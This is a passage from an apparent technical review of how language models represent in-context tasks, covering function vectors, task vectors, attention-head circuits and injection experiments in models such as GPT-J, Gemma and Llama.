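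When injected into zero-shot prompts, vectors rebuilt from three or five demonstrations recover most of the accuracy that the actual per-prompt vectors give. A smaller check with 20 demonstrations covered two tasks in two Gemma models. The fit was looser, with $R^2$ between 0.69 and 0.84 when the models ran intact, but the rebuilt vectors still reached 82% to 112% of the actual vectors' accuracy.

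These percentages compare one injected vector with another, so they don't show how either compares with real demonstrations. Each accuracy is also the best over a range of layers and scaling factors, with factors as high as 25 in Gemma-2 2B. Within those limits, the demonstrations seem to make similar contributions that add up, which would fit the conjecture that a task vector acts as a single demonstration.

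### Ambiguous demonstrations

The fitted weights change when demonstrations can influence one another. Wang and colleagues compared the intact model with an *uncontextualized* version, in which each demonstration and the query could attend only to itself, while the final position could still attend to everything. On ordinary prompts, the function-vector heads in the uncontextualized model usually favoured the latest demonstrations, and contextualization made their attention more even. For capitals with ten demonstrations in Gemma-2 2B, the average position of the attended demonstration was 5.98 in the uncontextualized model and 5.44 in the intact one. Even attention would give 5.5.

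Contextualization does something different when some demonstrations are ambiguous. "Let → let" fits both the past tense and plain copying, whereas "make → made" fits only the past tense. "Menu → menu" could be a translation into French or a copy. Wang and colleagues built prompts from five tasks like these, with about two ambiguous demonstrations for each unambiguous one.

In the past-tense task with ten demonstrations, three were unambiguous. Without contextualization, these three received 32% of the attention that function-vector heads in Gemma-2 2B gave to the demonstrations, just above the 30% of an even split. With contextualization, they received 61%. The fitted weights shifted similarly in prompts with five demonstrations, where the two unambiguous ones had 46% of the total weight without contextualization and 77% with it.

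In many of these prompts, the heads already had some preference for unambiguous demonstrations before contextualization. When Wang and colleagues replaced the keys of ambiguous demonstrations with keys from unambiguous ones, the preference disappeared, so it must come from the keys. Contextualization strengthens it, presumably because the model can encode that "make → made" adds something new when it follows "let → let".

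Bakalova and colleagues tested how much this affects the answer. When seven of the ten verbs were ambiguous, Gemma-2 2B still gave the right past tense 95% of the time, but the parallel circuit was right only 56% of the time, and its errors were mostly copies of the verb. Restoring a wide set of connections between demonstrations, including some that pass through the separators, raised accuracy to 90%.

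They then changed what the final position read from one type of demonstration at a time:

| Demonstrations replaced | Prompt that supplied the replacements | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 90% |
| Ambiguous | All ambiguous | 90% |
| Ambiguous | All unambiguous | 94% |
| Unambiguous | All ambiguous | 2% |
| Unambiguous | All unambiguous | 46% |

Replacing the ambiguous demonstrations did no harm, so even if they pick up the right task from their neighbours, this makes no difference to the answer. More surprisingly, accuracy fell by half in the last row, where the replacements were clear examples of the past tense taken from prompts with no ambiguous verbs. The model must therefore represent an unambiguous demonstration differently when it appears among ambiguous ones, in a way that lets it outweigh them. The shift in attention that Wang and colleagues found is a likely explanation. However,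 Bakalova and colleagues replaced keys and values together, so their experiment can't separate a change in how much attention a demonstration receives from a change in what the heads copy from it.

### Where the heads look and what they copy

Wang and colleagues did separate the two by extracting function vectors from four combinations. At the final attention step, they took the query vectors and keys (the QK side) from either the intact or the uncontextualized model, and independently took the values (the OV side) from either one. Let $F(q, v)$ be the model's accuracy when the resulting vector is injected, where $q = 1$ means contextualized query vectors and keys, $v = 1$ means contextualized values, and 0 means the uncontextualized versions. The total gain from contextualization is $G = F(1,1) - F(0,0)$.

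The gain from changing one part may depend on whether the other has changed already. A *Shapley split*, an idea from game theory for dividing credit among partners, averages over both orders:

$$\phi_{QK} = \tfrac12\big[F(1,0) - F(0,0)\big] + \tfrac12\big[F(1,1) - F(0,1)\big]$$

$$\phi_{V} = \tfrac12\big[F(0,1) - F(0,0)\big] + \tfrac12\big[F(1,1) - F(1,0)\big]$$

Here is an example with invented accuracies:

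| Invented example | Uncontextualized values | Contextualized values |
|---|---|---|
| Uncontextualized query vectors and keys | 40% | 45% |
| Contextualized query vectors and keys | 60% | 75% |

The total gain is 35 points. Changing where the heads attend adds 20 points if the values are still uncontextualized and 30 points if they are contextualized, which averages to $\phi_{QK} = 25$. Changing the values adds 5 points if attention is unchanged and 15 points if it has changed, which averages to $\phi_V = 10$. The two parts always add up to the total gain, even when each change increases the other's effect, as it does here.

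Wang and colleagues counted where the heads attend, or what they copy, as active if it contributed at least five percentage points. Across 180 combinations of model, ambiguous task, number of demonstrations and arrangement, where the heads attend was active in 146 and what they copy was active in 56. Only three combinations gained from the copied values alone. On ordinary tasks, neither part was active in 48 of 90 combinations. Contextualized values were also less reliable, and sometimes made the vector worse.

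Contextualization thus improves the function vector mostly by changing the mixture of demonstrations in it. A vector extracted from an intact model contains the improved mixture, so injecting it carries the benefit into a prompt where no contextualization took place.

An earlier result from Bakalova and colleagues seems to conflict with this. They replaced the keys or the query vectors that the final position uses with ones from other prompts for the same task, and accuracy barely changed on any of the five tasks. But they used ordinary prompts, in which every demonstration shows the task about equally well, so attending to the wrong one does little harm.

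### Features that detect a task and features that execute it

Cutting connections shows which positions matter but reveals little about how the model represents the task there. In *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to study this in Gemma 1 2B, an older model with 18 layers. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to express a model's internal state as a sum of a few directions, called *features*, chosen from a large dictionary. Many features have a recognizable meaning.

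Task vectors were hard to break down this way. A direct attempt gave more than ten features on average, most of them irrelevant, and the rebuilt vector worked less well. A task vector is an average over many prompts, so it doesn't resemble the individual states that the autoencoder learned from. Kharlapenko and colleagues therefore adjusted the feature weights $\theta$ to minimize

$$\mathcal L(\theta) = \mathcal L_{\text{NLL}}(\theta) + \lambda \lVert \theta \rVert_1$$

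The first term is the model's loss on zero-shot prompts after injection of the vector that $\theta$ describes. The second penalizes large weights and pushes most weights to zero. In Gemma 1 2B, this cut the number of features by about 70% while preserving the vector's effect.

Many of the remaining features are *task-execution features*, which become active just before the model has to do the task. For instance, the antonym feature is active on "and" in the phrase "hot and cold". In prompts with demonstrations, 89.8% of the execution features' activity falls on the arrows. A search for other features that affect the answer found *task-detection features*, which are active where a pair has just completed an instance of the task, with 96.8% of their activity on the outputs. The detection features work best when injected at layer 11, and the execution features at layer 12.

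To test whether the detection features drive the execution features, Kharlapenko and colleagues removed the detection features while keeping all attention weights frozen. The matching execution features became much less active for most tasks, though the link was weak for naming a person's profession and for turning verbs into their "-ing" form. Because the attention weights could not change, the effect must have passed through the values the heads copy and through the MLPs. Information about the task therefore reaches the final position through the values, even if contextualization mainly affects which demonstrations the heads draw on.

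This gives a fairly concrete account of injection. A zero-shot prompt has no outputs on which detection features could become active, and the injected vector supplies execution features directly. But the account is incomplete. Circuits of 500 nodes (each a feature at one type of token) kept on average only about 60% of the model's performance, on a scale where an empty circuit scores zero. The search left out the first ten layers, where much of the encoding probably happens. It also pooled all the outputs in a prompt, so it couldn't detect one demonstration influencing another.

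### Looking up similar demonstrations

So far the query has had a minor part. Cho, Kato and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, describe a process in which the query decides which demonstrations count. They studied text classification, such as judging whether a film review is positive, with four demonstrations per prompt and a colon before each label. Their circuit has three steps:

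1. The model encodes each text at the colon that follows it.
2. Heads copy that encoding to the label, whose position then represents both the text and the label.
3. Heads at the final colon look for labels whose texts resemble the query, and copy those labels.

The second and third steps form an induction circuit that matches meanings instead of tokens. Much of the evidence is indirect. For example, Cho and colleagues show that the states at the colons resemble the output of a separate model built to represent sentences. They also cut the connections for each step in Llama 3 8B, which gets 68.6% right on average over six datasets.

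| Connection cut in all layers | Change in accuracy (points) | Same number of random cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration text to its colon | −30.6 | −1.6 |
| Query text to the final colon | −28.4 | −0.6 |
| Colon to the label after it | −3.4 | −0.2 |
| Labels to the final colon | −10.2 | −0.1 |
| No cuts, but no demonstrations | −17.9 | |

Cutting the labels off from the final colon removes only about 57% of the demonstrations' benefit. If the demonstrations could influence the answer only through their labels, it would remove all of it. Cho and colleagues suggest three routes that run alongside the main one. Several copies of the circuit may operate at different depths. The model can also decode an answer directly from its encoding of the query, as it does without demonstrations. Finally, each colon has already gathered a prediction from the demonstrations before it, so the final colon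 can copy from earlier colons. Cutting all connections between colons lowers performance by 1.6 points.

Their measurements also suggest that demonstrations help the model encode the query text. This would be another way for demonstrations to help without any lookup, and it resembles the contextualized query Bakalova and colleagues found for capitals.

The small loss from cutting the second step is hard for this account to explain, because a lookup by similarity needs the text's encoding at the label. A label such as "positive" may already reveal much about the text before it, or information about the text may reach the label without passing through the colon, as it does in Gemma-2 2B on the tasks that Bakalova and colleagues used. They also object that cutting a connection can show that a pathway contributes, but not that it is sufficient.

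Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, provide stronger evidence for a lookup. They tested three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters on made-up labels, for example "foo" for pleasant sentences and "bar" for unpleasant ones, so that the labels' own meanings couldn't help. They measured the *margin*, the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one.

Swapping the two labels throughout the prompt reverses the right answer. In Qwen3-4B, the attention values at the labels in layers 21 to 29 accounted for 86% of the swap's effect. Replacing one demonstration's sentence with a sentence of the other class, while keeping the original labels, lowered the margin by 2.87 nats, and the attention keys at the labels in the same layers accounted for 2.35 nats of that drop. A replacement sentence of the same class changed the margin by only 0.08 nats. Each label's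 position thus works like an entry in a table, with the sentence's class as the key and the label as the value.

Heads in the upper layers match the query's class against these keys. Replacing the query with a sentence of the other class changed the margin by 1.33 nats, and the attention outputs of layers 21 to 29 at the final position accounted for 1.10 nats of that change. The lookup involves about 90 heads in Qwen, none of them essential. The other two models have the same division between keys and values, but the heads and their strengths differ.

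### What the query contributes

In these accounts, information about each input moves to the position of its output, and heads at the final position read it from there. The accounts differ on whether the query determines which outputs those heads read. Bakalova and colleagues found that it doesn't, since a query vector from another prompt worked equally well. In Gao and Gao's prompts, however, the query's class determines the answer.

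Most of the disagreement probably comes from differences between the tasks. In "hot → cold, up → down, big →", both pairs show the same task and neither contains the answer, so there is little reason to prefer either one. In a prompt with made-up labels, the answer is one of the labels shown, and only demonstrations of the query's class have the right one. Cho and colleagues also worked with classification, and they caution that their account may not hold when the right label isn't in the prompt.

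To test the query's role more directly, Wang and colleagues ran the model on an altered prompt, took the query vector at the final position, and substituted it into a run on the original prompt. On most ambiguous tasks, altering the query mainly changed the heads' total attention to the demonstrations. Altering the demonstrations changed which ones received more attention, and it degraded the function vector more. For capitalization, however, the query mattered more.

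Among ordinary tasks, the past-tense task depended more on the demonstrations and the capitals task more on the query. Bakalova and colleagues only replaced one country with another, which may be why they saw no effect on the capitals task. Wang and colleagues also altered the demonstrations to reverse the task or map each word to itself. The query vector these demonstrations produced often worked nearly as well as the original, so it evidently doesn't have to specify the exact task.

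If a task does depend on a lookup, a vector fixed in advance can't replace it. Suppose a lookup head writes $u_{\text{foo}}$ when the query is pleasant and $u_{\text{bar}}$ when it is unpleasant. Averaged over equal numbers of each, its output is

$$\tfrac12\,u_{\text{foo}} + \tfrac12\,u_{\text{bar}}$$

If the two outputs are equally strong, adding this average to a zero-shot prompt may lead the model to answer "foo" or "bar", but it promotes both labels equally. A vector from a single prompt would be no better, because it would push towards the same label for every query. The usual swap test inserts the head's average output, so it would give this head a low score. Function-vector heads are therefore likely to be heads whose output is useful for any query, and the method could miss heads that do lookups.

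A fixed vector can help more when the labels have meanings of their own. Gao and Gao gave their models the same prompts with ordinary labels, such as "animal" and "food", and again with those labels swapped. By comparing the two, they divided the margin into a part that follows the demonstrations (2.7 to 2.9 nats) and a part that follows the words' meanings (2.2 to 2.7 nats). The second part doesn't go through the lookup heads. A vector that only specified the set of possible labels could still help here, because the model can use what it already knows to choose between them.

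*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning via Attention* (2025) similarly distinguishes heads that recognize the set of labels from heads that turn the model's state towards the right label. Vectors built from the first group matter most for classification with fixed labels, while vectors from the second group work better when the model generates an open-ended answer.

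## Injecting the vector in place of the examples

Cutting connections shows how the model builds up task information at the final position. In an injection experiment, researchers supply that information directly as a vector, usually while the model processes a prompt with no demonstrations, and count how often it still answers correctly. If it does, it doesn't need the steps the intervention skipped. But researchers have used several interventions, and they don't all skip the same steps.

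### What each intervention skips

Hendel and colleagues overwrite the final-position state after a middle layer $L$ with one from a prompt that has demonstrations. Todd and colleagues add a function vector $v_t$ to the existing state, and in their swap test they replace the output of a single head:

$$\text{overwriting: } h_L \leftarrow h_L^{\text{demo}} \qquad \text{adding: } h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + v_t \qquad \text{swapping: } a_{\ell k} \leftarrow \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell k}$$

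Overwriting and adding usually take place in a zero-shot prompt, and swapping in a shuffled-label prompt.

| Step | Overwriting (zero-shot) | Adding (zero-shot) | Swapping one head (shuffled labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding each pair | Skipped | Skipped | Runs on mismatched pairs |
| Contextualization | Skipped, including for the query | Skipped, including for the query | Runs, but the pairs show no consistent task |
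| Aggregation up to the injection | Runs with no demonstrations to read; the overwrite erases the result | Runs with no demonstrations to read; the result stays | Runs on mismatched pairs, except in the swapped head |
| Aggregation after the injection | Runs with no demonstrations to read | Runs with no demonstrations to read | Runs on mismatched pairs |
| Query information at the final position | Erased, so later layers must fetch it again | Stays | Stays |
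| Execution | Runs | Runs | Runs |

An attention head still produces an output when the prompt has no demonstrations. Its attention weights must add up to one, so at the arrow in "big →" it divides its attention between "big", the arrow itself and any start-of-text token. Its OV circuit then copies information from those tokens into the residual stream. Adding a function vector doesn't remove this output, so later layers receive the heads' average output from prompts with demonstrations added to their actual output on "big →".

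The early layers also process "big" at its own position as usual, since neither overwriting nor adding changes anything there.

### Delivering the heads' output early

In GPT-J, which has 28 layers numbered from 0, Todd and colleagues usually add the vector after layer 9, so layer 10 is the first to process it. Three of the ten function-vector heads are in layers 8, 12 and 24. In a normal prompt, the head in layer 8 has written its output by the end of layer 9, but the other two write theirs three and fifteen layers later. The injected vector contains the outputs of all ten heads at once, so the layers between the injection and the later heads can use information that would normally reach them later or not at all.

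A function vector is not a copy of any state the model passes through, which may help explain why adding it works better than adding the average of the whole final-position state. When Todd and colleagues added that average, GPT-J's zero-shot accuracy on six tasks rose only from 5.5% to 9.5%, compared with 57.5% for the function vector. A state taken at layer 9 can't include anything that later heads write. Adding it also roughly doubles whatever the two prompts have in common, such as their punctuation.

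If early delivery made no difference, returning each head's average output to its own layer should work as well as adding the sum at one layer. It did on most tasks in GPT-J. But in *Fast & Faithful Function Vectors*, Pham, Segeler and colleagues (2026) used 20 heads in three newer models, Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B, and found that returning the outputs to their own layers gave higher accuracy in every model, by up to 15.6 percentage points. They compared this with adding the sum at its best layer, so a badly chosen layer doesn't explain the gap. However, their vectors came from instructions rather than demonstrations, and instructions depend on a partly different and more scattered set of heads. Early delivery could reduce accuracy less for vectors from demonstrations.

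The heads that supplied the vector still run after an injection, and those in later layers can read the vector at the final position. Removing them during the injection would show whether they still contribute. In Wessel's similar experiment with letter-like patterns, the vector fully replaced the symbolic induction heads on ABB patterns but only partly on ABA patterns. However, those heads may not be the ones that carry function vectors for word tasks. For antonyms in GPT-J, the equivalent test would inject the vector with the ten heads intact and again with them removed. A drop in accuracy after removal would suggest that some of them help execute the task, or that their output on the bare prompt is useful.

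### Overwriting the state

Hendel and colleagues use a dummy query to keep the real query from affecting the vector, and a zero-shot prompt to keep the later layers from accessing the demonstrations. They also tried blocking attention to the query instead of using a dummy, but this worked poorly.

The experiments covered 18 tasks with single-token answers, involving letters and lists, translation, grammar and word relations, and facts. They used seven models from the LLaMA, GPT-J and Pythia families, with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. The layer $L$ was chosen for each model using separate queries. In the three LLaMA models, accuracy peaked at a similar layer despite their different depths.

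Overwriting preserved about 80–90% of each model's accuracy with demonstrations, averaged over the tasks. Without the injection, the figure for the zero-shot prompt was 10–20%. The models can therefore fetch the query again and apply the task to it after layer $L$, at least on these tasks.

The choice of demonstrations has little effect on the task vector. Hendel and colleagues made 50 vectors for each task in LLaMA 7B, using different demonstrations and a different dummy query for each vector. The vectors formed a separate cluster for each task, with related tasks close together.

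The later layers had no access to demonstrations in these tests, so it remained unclear whether they would use demonstrations when available. Hendel and colleagues therefore paired tasks that take the same kind of input, gave the model demonstrations of one task, and overwrote the state with a task vector for the other.

| Task in the demonstrations | Task of the injected vector | Accuracy on the demonstrated task, no injection | Accuracy on the injected task |
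|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | Convert to upper case | 92% | 77% |
| Last item in a list | First item in a list | 95% | 78% |
| Past tense | "-ing" form | 96% | 95% |

The model mostly did the injected task, so anything the later layers read directly from the demonstrations was too weak to outweigh the injected state. The contradictory demonstrations may have barely lowered accuracy. If overwriting preserves 80–90% of normal accuracy, 77% and 78% are close to what one would expect with no demonstrations in the prompt.

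Hendel and colleagues conclude that the model mainly relies on the vector and largely disregards the demonstrations. That holds when the two conflict, but in a normal prompt the state and the demonstrations agree, so a later head could add support for the right answer without overriding anything. The injected state can also change where later heads attend, because their query vectors are computed from it. For example, a head matching "-ing" forms may find nothing relevant in a list of past tenses. The test also can't detect information about the query's type that the demonstrations pass to it, since that information fits both tasks equally well.

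Results from Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, suggest that later layers benefit from demonstrations. They overwrote the state after the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B with vectors from eight-shot prompts that had a different query. Average accuracy on seven datasets was 37.8% in zero-shot prompts and 56.1% in prompts that still had eight demonstrations of the same task. Because the overwritten position had the same kind of content in both cases, the extra 18 points must come either from what the demonstrations had added at the query's own position or from heads above the middle layer that attend directly to the demonstrations.

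Without injection, the model scored just under 80% on the eight-shot prompts, so replacing the state with one from another query also removed something the model needed, presumably information specific to the real query. Four of the seven datasets are classification tasks, where the prompt shows the possible labels and attention heads may look up the one that fits the query. Both effects could be smaller on tasks like those Hendel and colleagues used.

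### Adding a function vector

Todd and colleagues added each vector about a third of the way through the model's layers, at layer 9 in GPT-J, 15 in GPT-NeoX and 26 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. The table gives average accuracy on only the queries that the model answers correctly after ten demonstrations.

| Model and tasks | Shuffled labels | Shuffled labels with vector | Zero-shot | Zero-shot with vector |
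|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, six tasks | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX, six tasks | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 70B, six tasks | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |
| GPT-J, 34 other tasks | | 80.4% | | 46.1% |
| Llama 2 70B, 34 other tasks | | 93.0% | | 74.2% |

Because of the filter, 57.5% means that the vector recovered a little over half of the answers that ten demonstrations would have produced, not that GPT-J gets 57.5% of all queries right. When Todd and colleagues dropped the filter for GPT-J, accuracy changed little, though it fell slightly on a few tasks.

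The vector adds about 52 percentage points to GPT-J's accuracy in both zero-shot and shuffled-label prompts. Accuracy is much higher with shuffled labels even before the vector is added, because those prompts already show the layout and the kind of answer, and it remains much higher afterward. The vector reduces errors by about 85% in shuffled-label prompts, compared with 55% in zero-shot prompts. Llama 2 70B depends less on being shown the layout and the kind of answer. With the vector, its zero-shot accuracy is 13 points below its shuffled-label accuracy, compared with 33 points for GPT-J.

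The averages also include tasks on which the vector failed. In GPT-J, it had little effect on zero-shot accuracy for synonyms, sentiment, naming an athlete's sport and putting a word's first letter in lower case. It worked well for some cyclic tasks, such as naming the next item in a sequence. With the next-item vector, GPT-J answered "December" with "January" and "z" with "a", instead of just repeating the query as it had without the vector.

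The vector might work only by making a set of plausible answers more likely, such as the names of capitals. Todd and colleagues tested this by passing function vectors directly through the model's last step, which converts a state into word probabilities. The capitals vector gave high probabilities to "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris", and the past-tense vector to verbs such as "received" and "changed". They then built new vectors that produce the same probabilities, either for the top 100 words or for the whole vocabulary, and injected these into GPT-J.

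| Task | Function vector | Matches top 100 words | Matches all words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Capitalize | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| Country to capital | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Past tense | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Plural | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |

On four of the six tasks, the vector that matches the top 100 words is almost useless. It does much better on capitals, probably because a country and the instruction "name a capital" are enough to determine the answer. For antonyms, a set of typical answers doesn't indicate which word is the opposite of "big". The vectors that match every word come close to the function vector on antonyms and French, but they don't equal it on any task. A function vector therefore supplies more than the range of possible answers, though for some tasks that range accounts for much of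 its effect.

### Ordinary sentences and combined vectors

The zero-shot prompts in Todd and colleagues' experiments are still formatted as questions, with "Q:" before the query and "A:" after it. They also tried 20 other layouts, where the vectors raised GPT-J's average zero-shot accuracy from 6.2% to 40.0%. They then tested the vectors in sentences without this kind of layout. In one test, they replaced x with a word in "The word 'x', means" and checked whether the right answer appeared in the next five tokens. The antonym vector raised this rate from 1.5% to 55.2%. In a sentence that introduces a *synonym* of the word, it raised the rate of antonyms from 2.4% to 52.7%. The vector can thus outweigh an explicit cue in the prompt, much as the injected state outweighed the demonstrations in Hendel and colleagues' conflict test.

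The effect depends on the wording of the prompt. The past-tense vector produced the right form 67.2% of the time after "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", but only 16.1% of the time after "When I think of x, I usually". With the French vector, GPT-J sometimes continued the sentence in French, although the demonstrations had contained only single words. The researchers added the vector again at every new token, so its effect didn't have to last from one token to the next.

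Todd and colleagues also built vectors for tasks that no source prompt had demonstrated. Naming the capital of the last country in a list combines two operations, choosing an item and converting it. They made a vector for it from three simpler tasks:

$$v_{\text{last, capital}} = v_{\text{first, capital}} + v_{\text{last, copy}} - v_{\text{first, copy}}$$

In GPT-J, this vector gave the right capital in 60% of zero-shot prompts, compared with 15% for a vector taken from demonstrations of the task itself and 32% for ten demonstrations in the prompt. The model executed the combined task without having encoded, contextualized or aggregated an example of it. But the method is unreliable. On the same task in Llama 2 13B, the combined vector scored 37%, while the ordinary vector scored 73% and demonstrations scored 86%. For translating the last item in a list into French, it scored 6% in GPT-J,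 compared with 45% for demonstrations.

### Injecting late

Function vectors work best when injected into the early and middle layers. About two thirds of the way through the model, their effect on most tasks drops sharply, and by the last layers it is close to zero. In Llama 2 70B, the drop comes after layer 48 of 80. Todd and colleagues infer that the vector triggers further computation in the middle layers, because a vector that directly raised the probability of the answer would work just as well near the end. Experiments that trace the vector's effects through later layers could show how they carry out that computation.

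The layer 24 head in GPT-J is hard to explain on this account, because injection stops working at around layer 19, yet the head's average output makes the right answer more likely in the swap test. A head this late may raise the answer's probability more directly, in which case the ten outputs in GPT-J's function vector don't all play the same role. The shuffled-label prompt used in the swap test also helps the model more than a zero-shot prompt does.

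### How widely injection works

Yin and Steinhardt repeated the injection test in their twelve models, with 40 tasks and 1,000 queries per task. They built each vector from the top 2% of heads and added it a third of the way through the model's layers. In every model except Pythia 2.8B, the vector restored most of the accuracy of a normal prompt. But they used only shuffled-label prompts, where a vector has less to supply.

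They suggest that Pythia 2.8B fails because its heads are small, with 80 dimensions compared with 128 in models of similar size. This explanation doesn't fit their other models very well. GPT-2 XL didn't fail, though its heads have only 64 dimensions, and neither did Pythia 6.9B, though its heads are smaller relative to its parameter count than those of Pythia 2.8B.

In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested zero-shot injection in up to 36 models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Their 11 tasks were antonyms, the past tense, capitals, and translation between English and four other languages in both directions. They measured how often an injected vector reached a given share of the accuracy the model had with five demonstrations. For function vectors, they first tried a default setting, then searched over the number of heads and a multiplier for the vector's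 strength.

| Share of five-shot accuracy | Function vector, default | Function vector, after search | Task vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | 47% of cases | 76% | 69% |
| At least 75% | 37% | 68% | 54% |
| At least 90% | 20% | 52% | 35% |
| 100% | 12% | 28% | 16% |

Each case is one model on one task. Da Silva and colleagues took the best score over all layers, which makes the figures generous. Even so, a default function vector reached less than half of five-shot accuracy in most cases. Hendel and colleagues' 80–90% is an average over models and tasks that mostly suit the method, and it doesn't predict how well a task vector will work in a new case.

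Da Silva and colleagues found that translation out of English was the hardest kind of task for function vectors and needed outputs from more heads, usually 64 or 128. Task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters. Training after the initial language modelling tended to improve function vectors but make task vectors worse, so the two methods probably don't capture quite the same thing. No feature of the models' architecture clearly explained which ones responded to the vectors.

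In Mistral 7B, the capitals vector had no effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half of all the heads in the model. A sum over that many heads approaches everything that attention writes at the final position, rather than the output of a small specialized group, so its success is little evidence of which heads carry the task.

Some failures may be due to strict scoring, since these experiments usually count an answer as correct only if the most likely token matches the expected one. Pham and colleagues examined 41 wrong answers from their antonym experiment and found that 26 were synonyms of the expected word or fragments such as "un-" that could begin a valid antonym. Counting those as correct would raise accuracy to 96%. But strict scoring also lowers the five-shot baseline in Da Silva and colleagues' comparison, so it can't easily explain why so many vectors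 score below half that baseline.

### Vectors trained for the purpose

When a vector fails, the fault could lie in the vector or in the later layers, which might be unable to do the task without real demonstrations. Yang, Cho and colleagues separated these possibilities by training a vector instead of extracting one. They froze the model, added an adjustable vector $\theta$ to a zero-shot prompt, and used gradient descent to minimize

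$$-\log p(y_q \mid x_q, \theta)$$

where $x_q$ is the query and $y_q$ the right answer. For a single injection, the vector has one adjustable number for each dimension of the residual stream. The table gives average accuracy in Llama 3.1 8B on the same seven datasets as before: capitals, antonyms, capitalized first letters and four kinds of text classification.

| Where the injection takes place | Overwritten state | Function vector | Trained vector |
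|---|---|---|---|
| Final position, middle layer | 37.8% | 37.3% | 83.5% |
| Fourth token, middle layer | 2.2% | 2.7% | 78.4% |
| Last five positions, middle layer | 18.0% | 31.9% | 86.4% |
| Final position, every fourth layer | 19.2% | 6.1% | 82.4% |
| Last five positions, every fourth layer | 18.2% | 0.4% | 51.4% |
| Final position, middle layer, with eight demonstrations | 56.1% | 74.8% | 84.6% |

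In the first row, only the vector differs. The trained vector scores higher than the eight-shot prompts, which score just under 80%, so the later layers can evidently do these tasks from one fixed vector and a query without examples. The function vector must therefore score lower than the trained one because of what it contains. It also scores lower here than in Todd and colleagues' experiments, but they used a different layer, counted only queries the model could already answer, and averaged over word tasks, whereas the tasks here are mostly classification.

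The demonstrations' other routes may still matter in a normal prompt, because training can put anything useful into the vector, including a substitute for what the query would have picked up from earlier examples. Training also uses labelled answers, so it can teach the model something that eight demonstrations don't reveal. It is in effect a small form of fine-tuning, and Yang, Cho and colleagues compare it with other fine-tuning methods. The trained vector shows what the later layers can use, but it isn't evidence that the function-vector heads ever produce such a vector.

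A trained vector also doesn't necessarily represent the task in a general way. A vector trained for judging whether one sentence follows from another scored 46.2% on a second dataset of the same kind with the same labels, "true" and "false", and at most 1.3% on the other five datasets. With two labels to choose from, 46.2% is no better than guessing, so the vector seems to have transferred the labels without the rule for choosing between them.

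In the last row, adding a function vector to a prompt that already has demonstrations lowers accuracy by a few points, as expected if the vector mostly repeats what the heads have already written. The trained vector raises accuracy by about five points, so it must contain something the demonstrations did not supply.

Trained vectors also keep some of their effect when injected in late layers, where extracted vectors fail, although the trained vectors may act more directly on the answer there. The late-layer collapse that Todd and colleagues saw is therefore a limitation of the vectors they extracted.

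### Where in the prompt a usable state exists

Experimenters nearly always take the vector from the last token before the answer. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, checked whether other tokens would work as well. They used Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters and prompts in the "Q: … A: …" layout. Following Hendel and colleagues' method, they overwrote states in zero-shot prompts at the best layer for each task.

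States taken from the colon after "A" worked on 12 of 14 simple tasks and improved with more demonstrations, roughly in step with the model's own accuracy. The two exceptions were counting the colours and counting the fruits in a list of three words, where even a state taken after 32 demonstrations gave less than half the accuracy of the demonstrations themselves. Li and colleagues suggest that the model has to keep a running count, which one state may not be able to set up.

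They then tried the states of the other tokens that every prompt shares: the "Q", the colon after it, the line break before "A" and the "A" itself. They placed each state at the matching token of the zero-shot prompt. Accuracy was close to zero on most tasks. The few successes in Gemma probably came from answers that begin with the same token as the query, which the model can get right by copying.

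A lack of task information in those tokens doesn't explain this result, because a linear classifier could tell the 14 tasks apart almost perfectly from any of them once the prompt had shown one full example. Some of that accuracy could reflect differences in vocabulary, but the classifier also did well on a subset of tasks with shared vocabulary. A token's state can therefore contain enough information to identify the task without causing the model to perform it.

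The contrast is not clear-cut. A state placed at "Q" can only help if heads at the final colon read it, so a failure could mean that the information was in the wrong place. Li and colleagues partly restored the task by moving states from the colon after "Q" to the colon before the answer. In Qwen3 models, placing a good task vector at some of the other tokens also had an effect. Trained vectors give stronger evidence, since one injected at the fourth token of the prompt still reached 78.4%. The model can evidently use information at other positions, but it seems to assemble a ready-to-use version mainly at the position where it is about to answer.

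In a prompt with ten demonstrations, the model reaches that point at the colon in each demonstration and again after the query, so it seems to build a usable state afresh before each answer instead of carrying one through the prompt. An injection supplies only the last of these states. That may be enough for a one-word answer, but Li and colleagues also tested longer answers, such as the antonyms of three words in a row. They injected the vector once, before the first word, and accuracy often fell from one word to the next, although it held up well for some repeated tasks and operations on whole lists.

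The effect was strongest when each word required a different task. In that case, a vector taken from demonstrations of the whole sequence supported only the first task. Usable states for the later tasks formed at the commas between the answers, but injecting at the commas alone didn't fully restore those tasks. When the prompt contains real demonstrations, the heads can attend to them again at each comma, but a zero-shot prompt with a single injected vector has no demonstrations to attend to.

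## Following the injected vector through the later layers

After an injection at layer 9, GPT-J runs eighteen more layers before it answers. Those layers would only need to pass the answer on to the output if the vector already encoded it, but if the vector specifies a task, they have to locate the query and compute the answer, as they would in a prompt with demonstrations.

### Decoding the vector into words

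Todd and colleagues had early evidence for the second possibility, since the vectors they rebuilt from a function vector's top 100 decoded words mostly failed. Write $D(v)$ for the word probabilities that the model's last step gives for a vector $v$, and $Q$ for the function vector's own probabilities, cut down to the top 100 words. They searched for

$$\hat v = \arg\min_v \mathrm{CE}\big(Q, D(v)\big)$$

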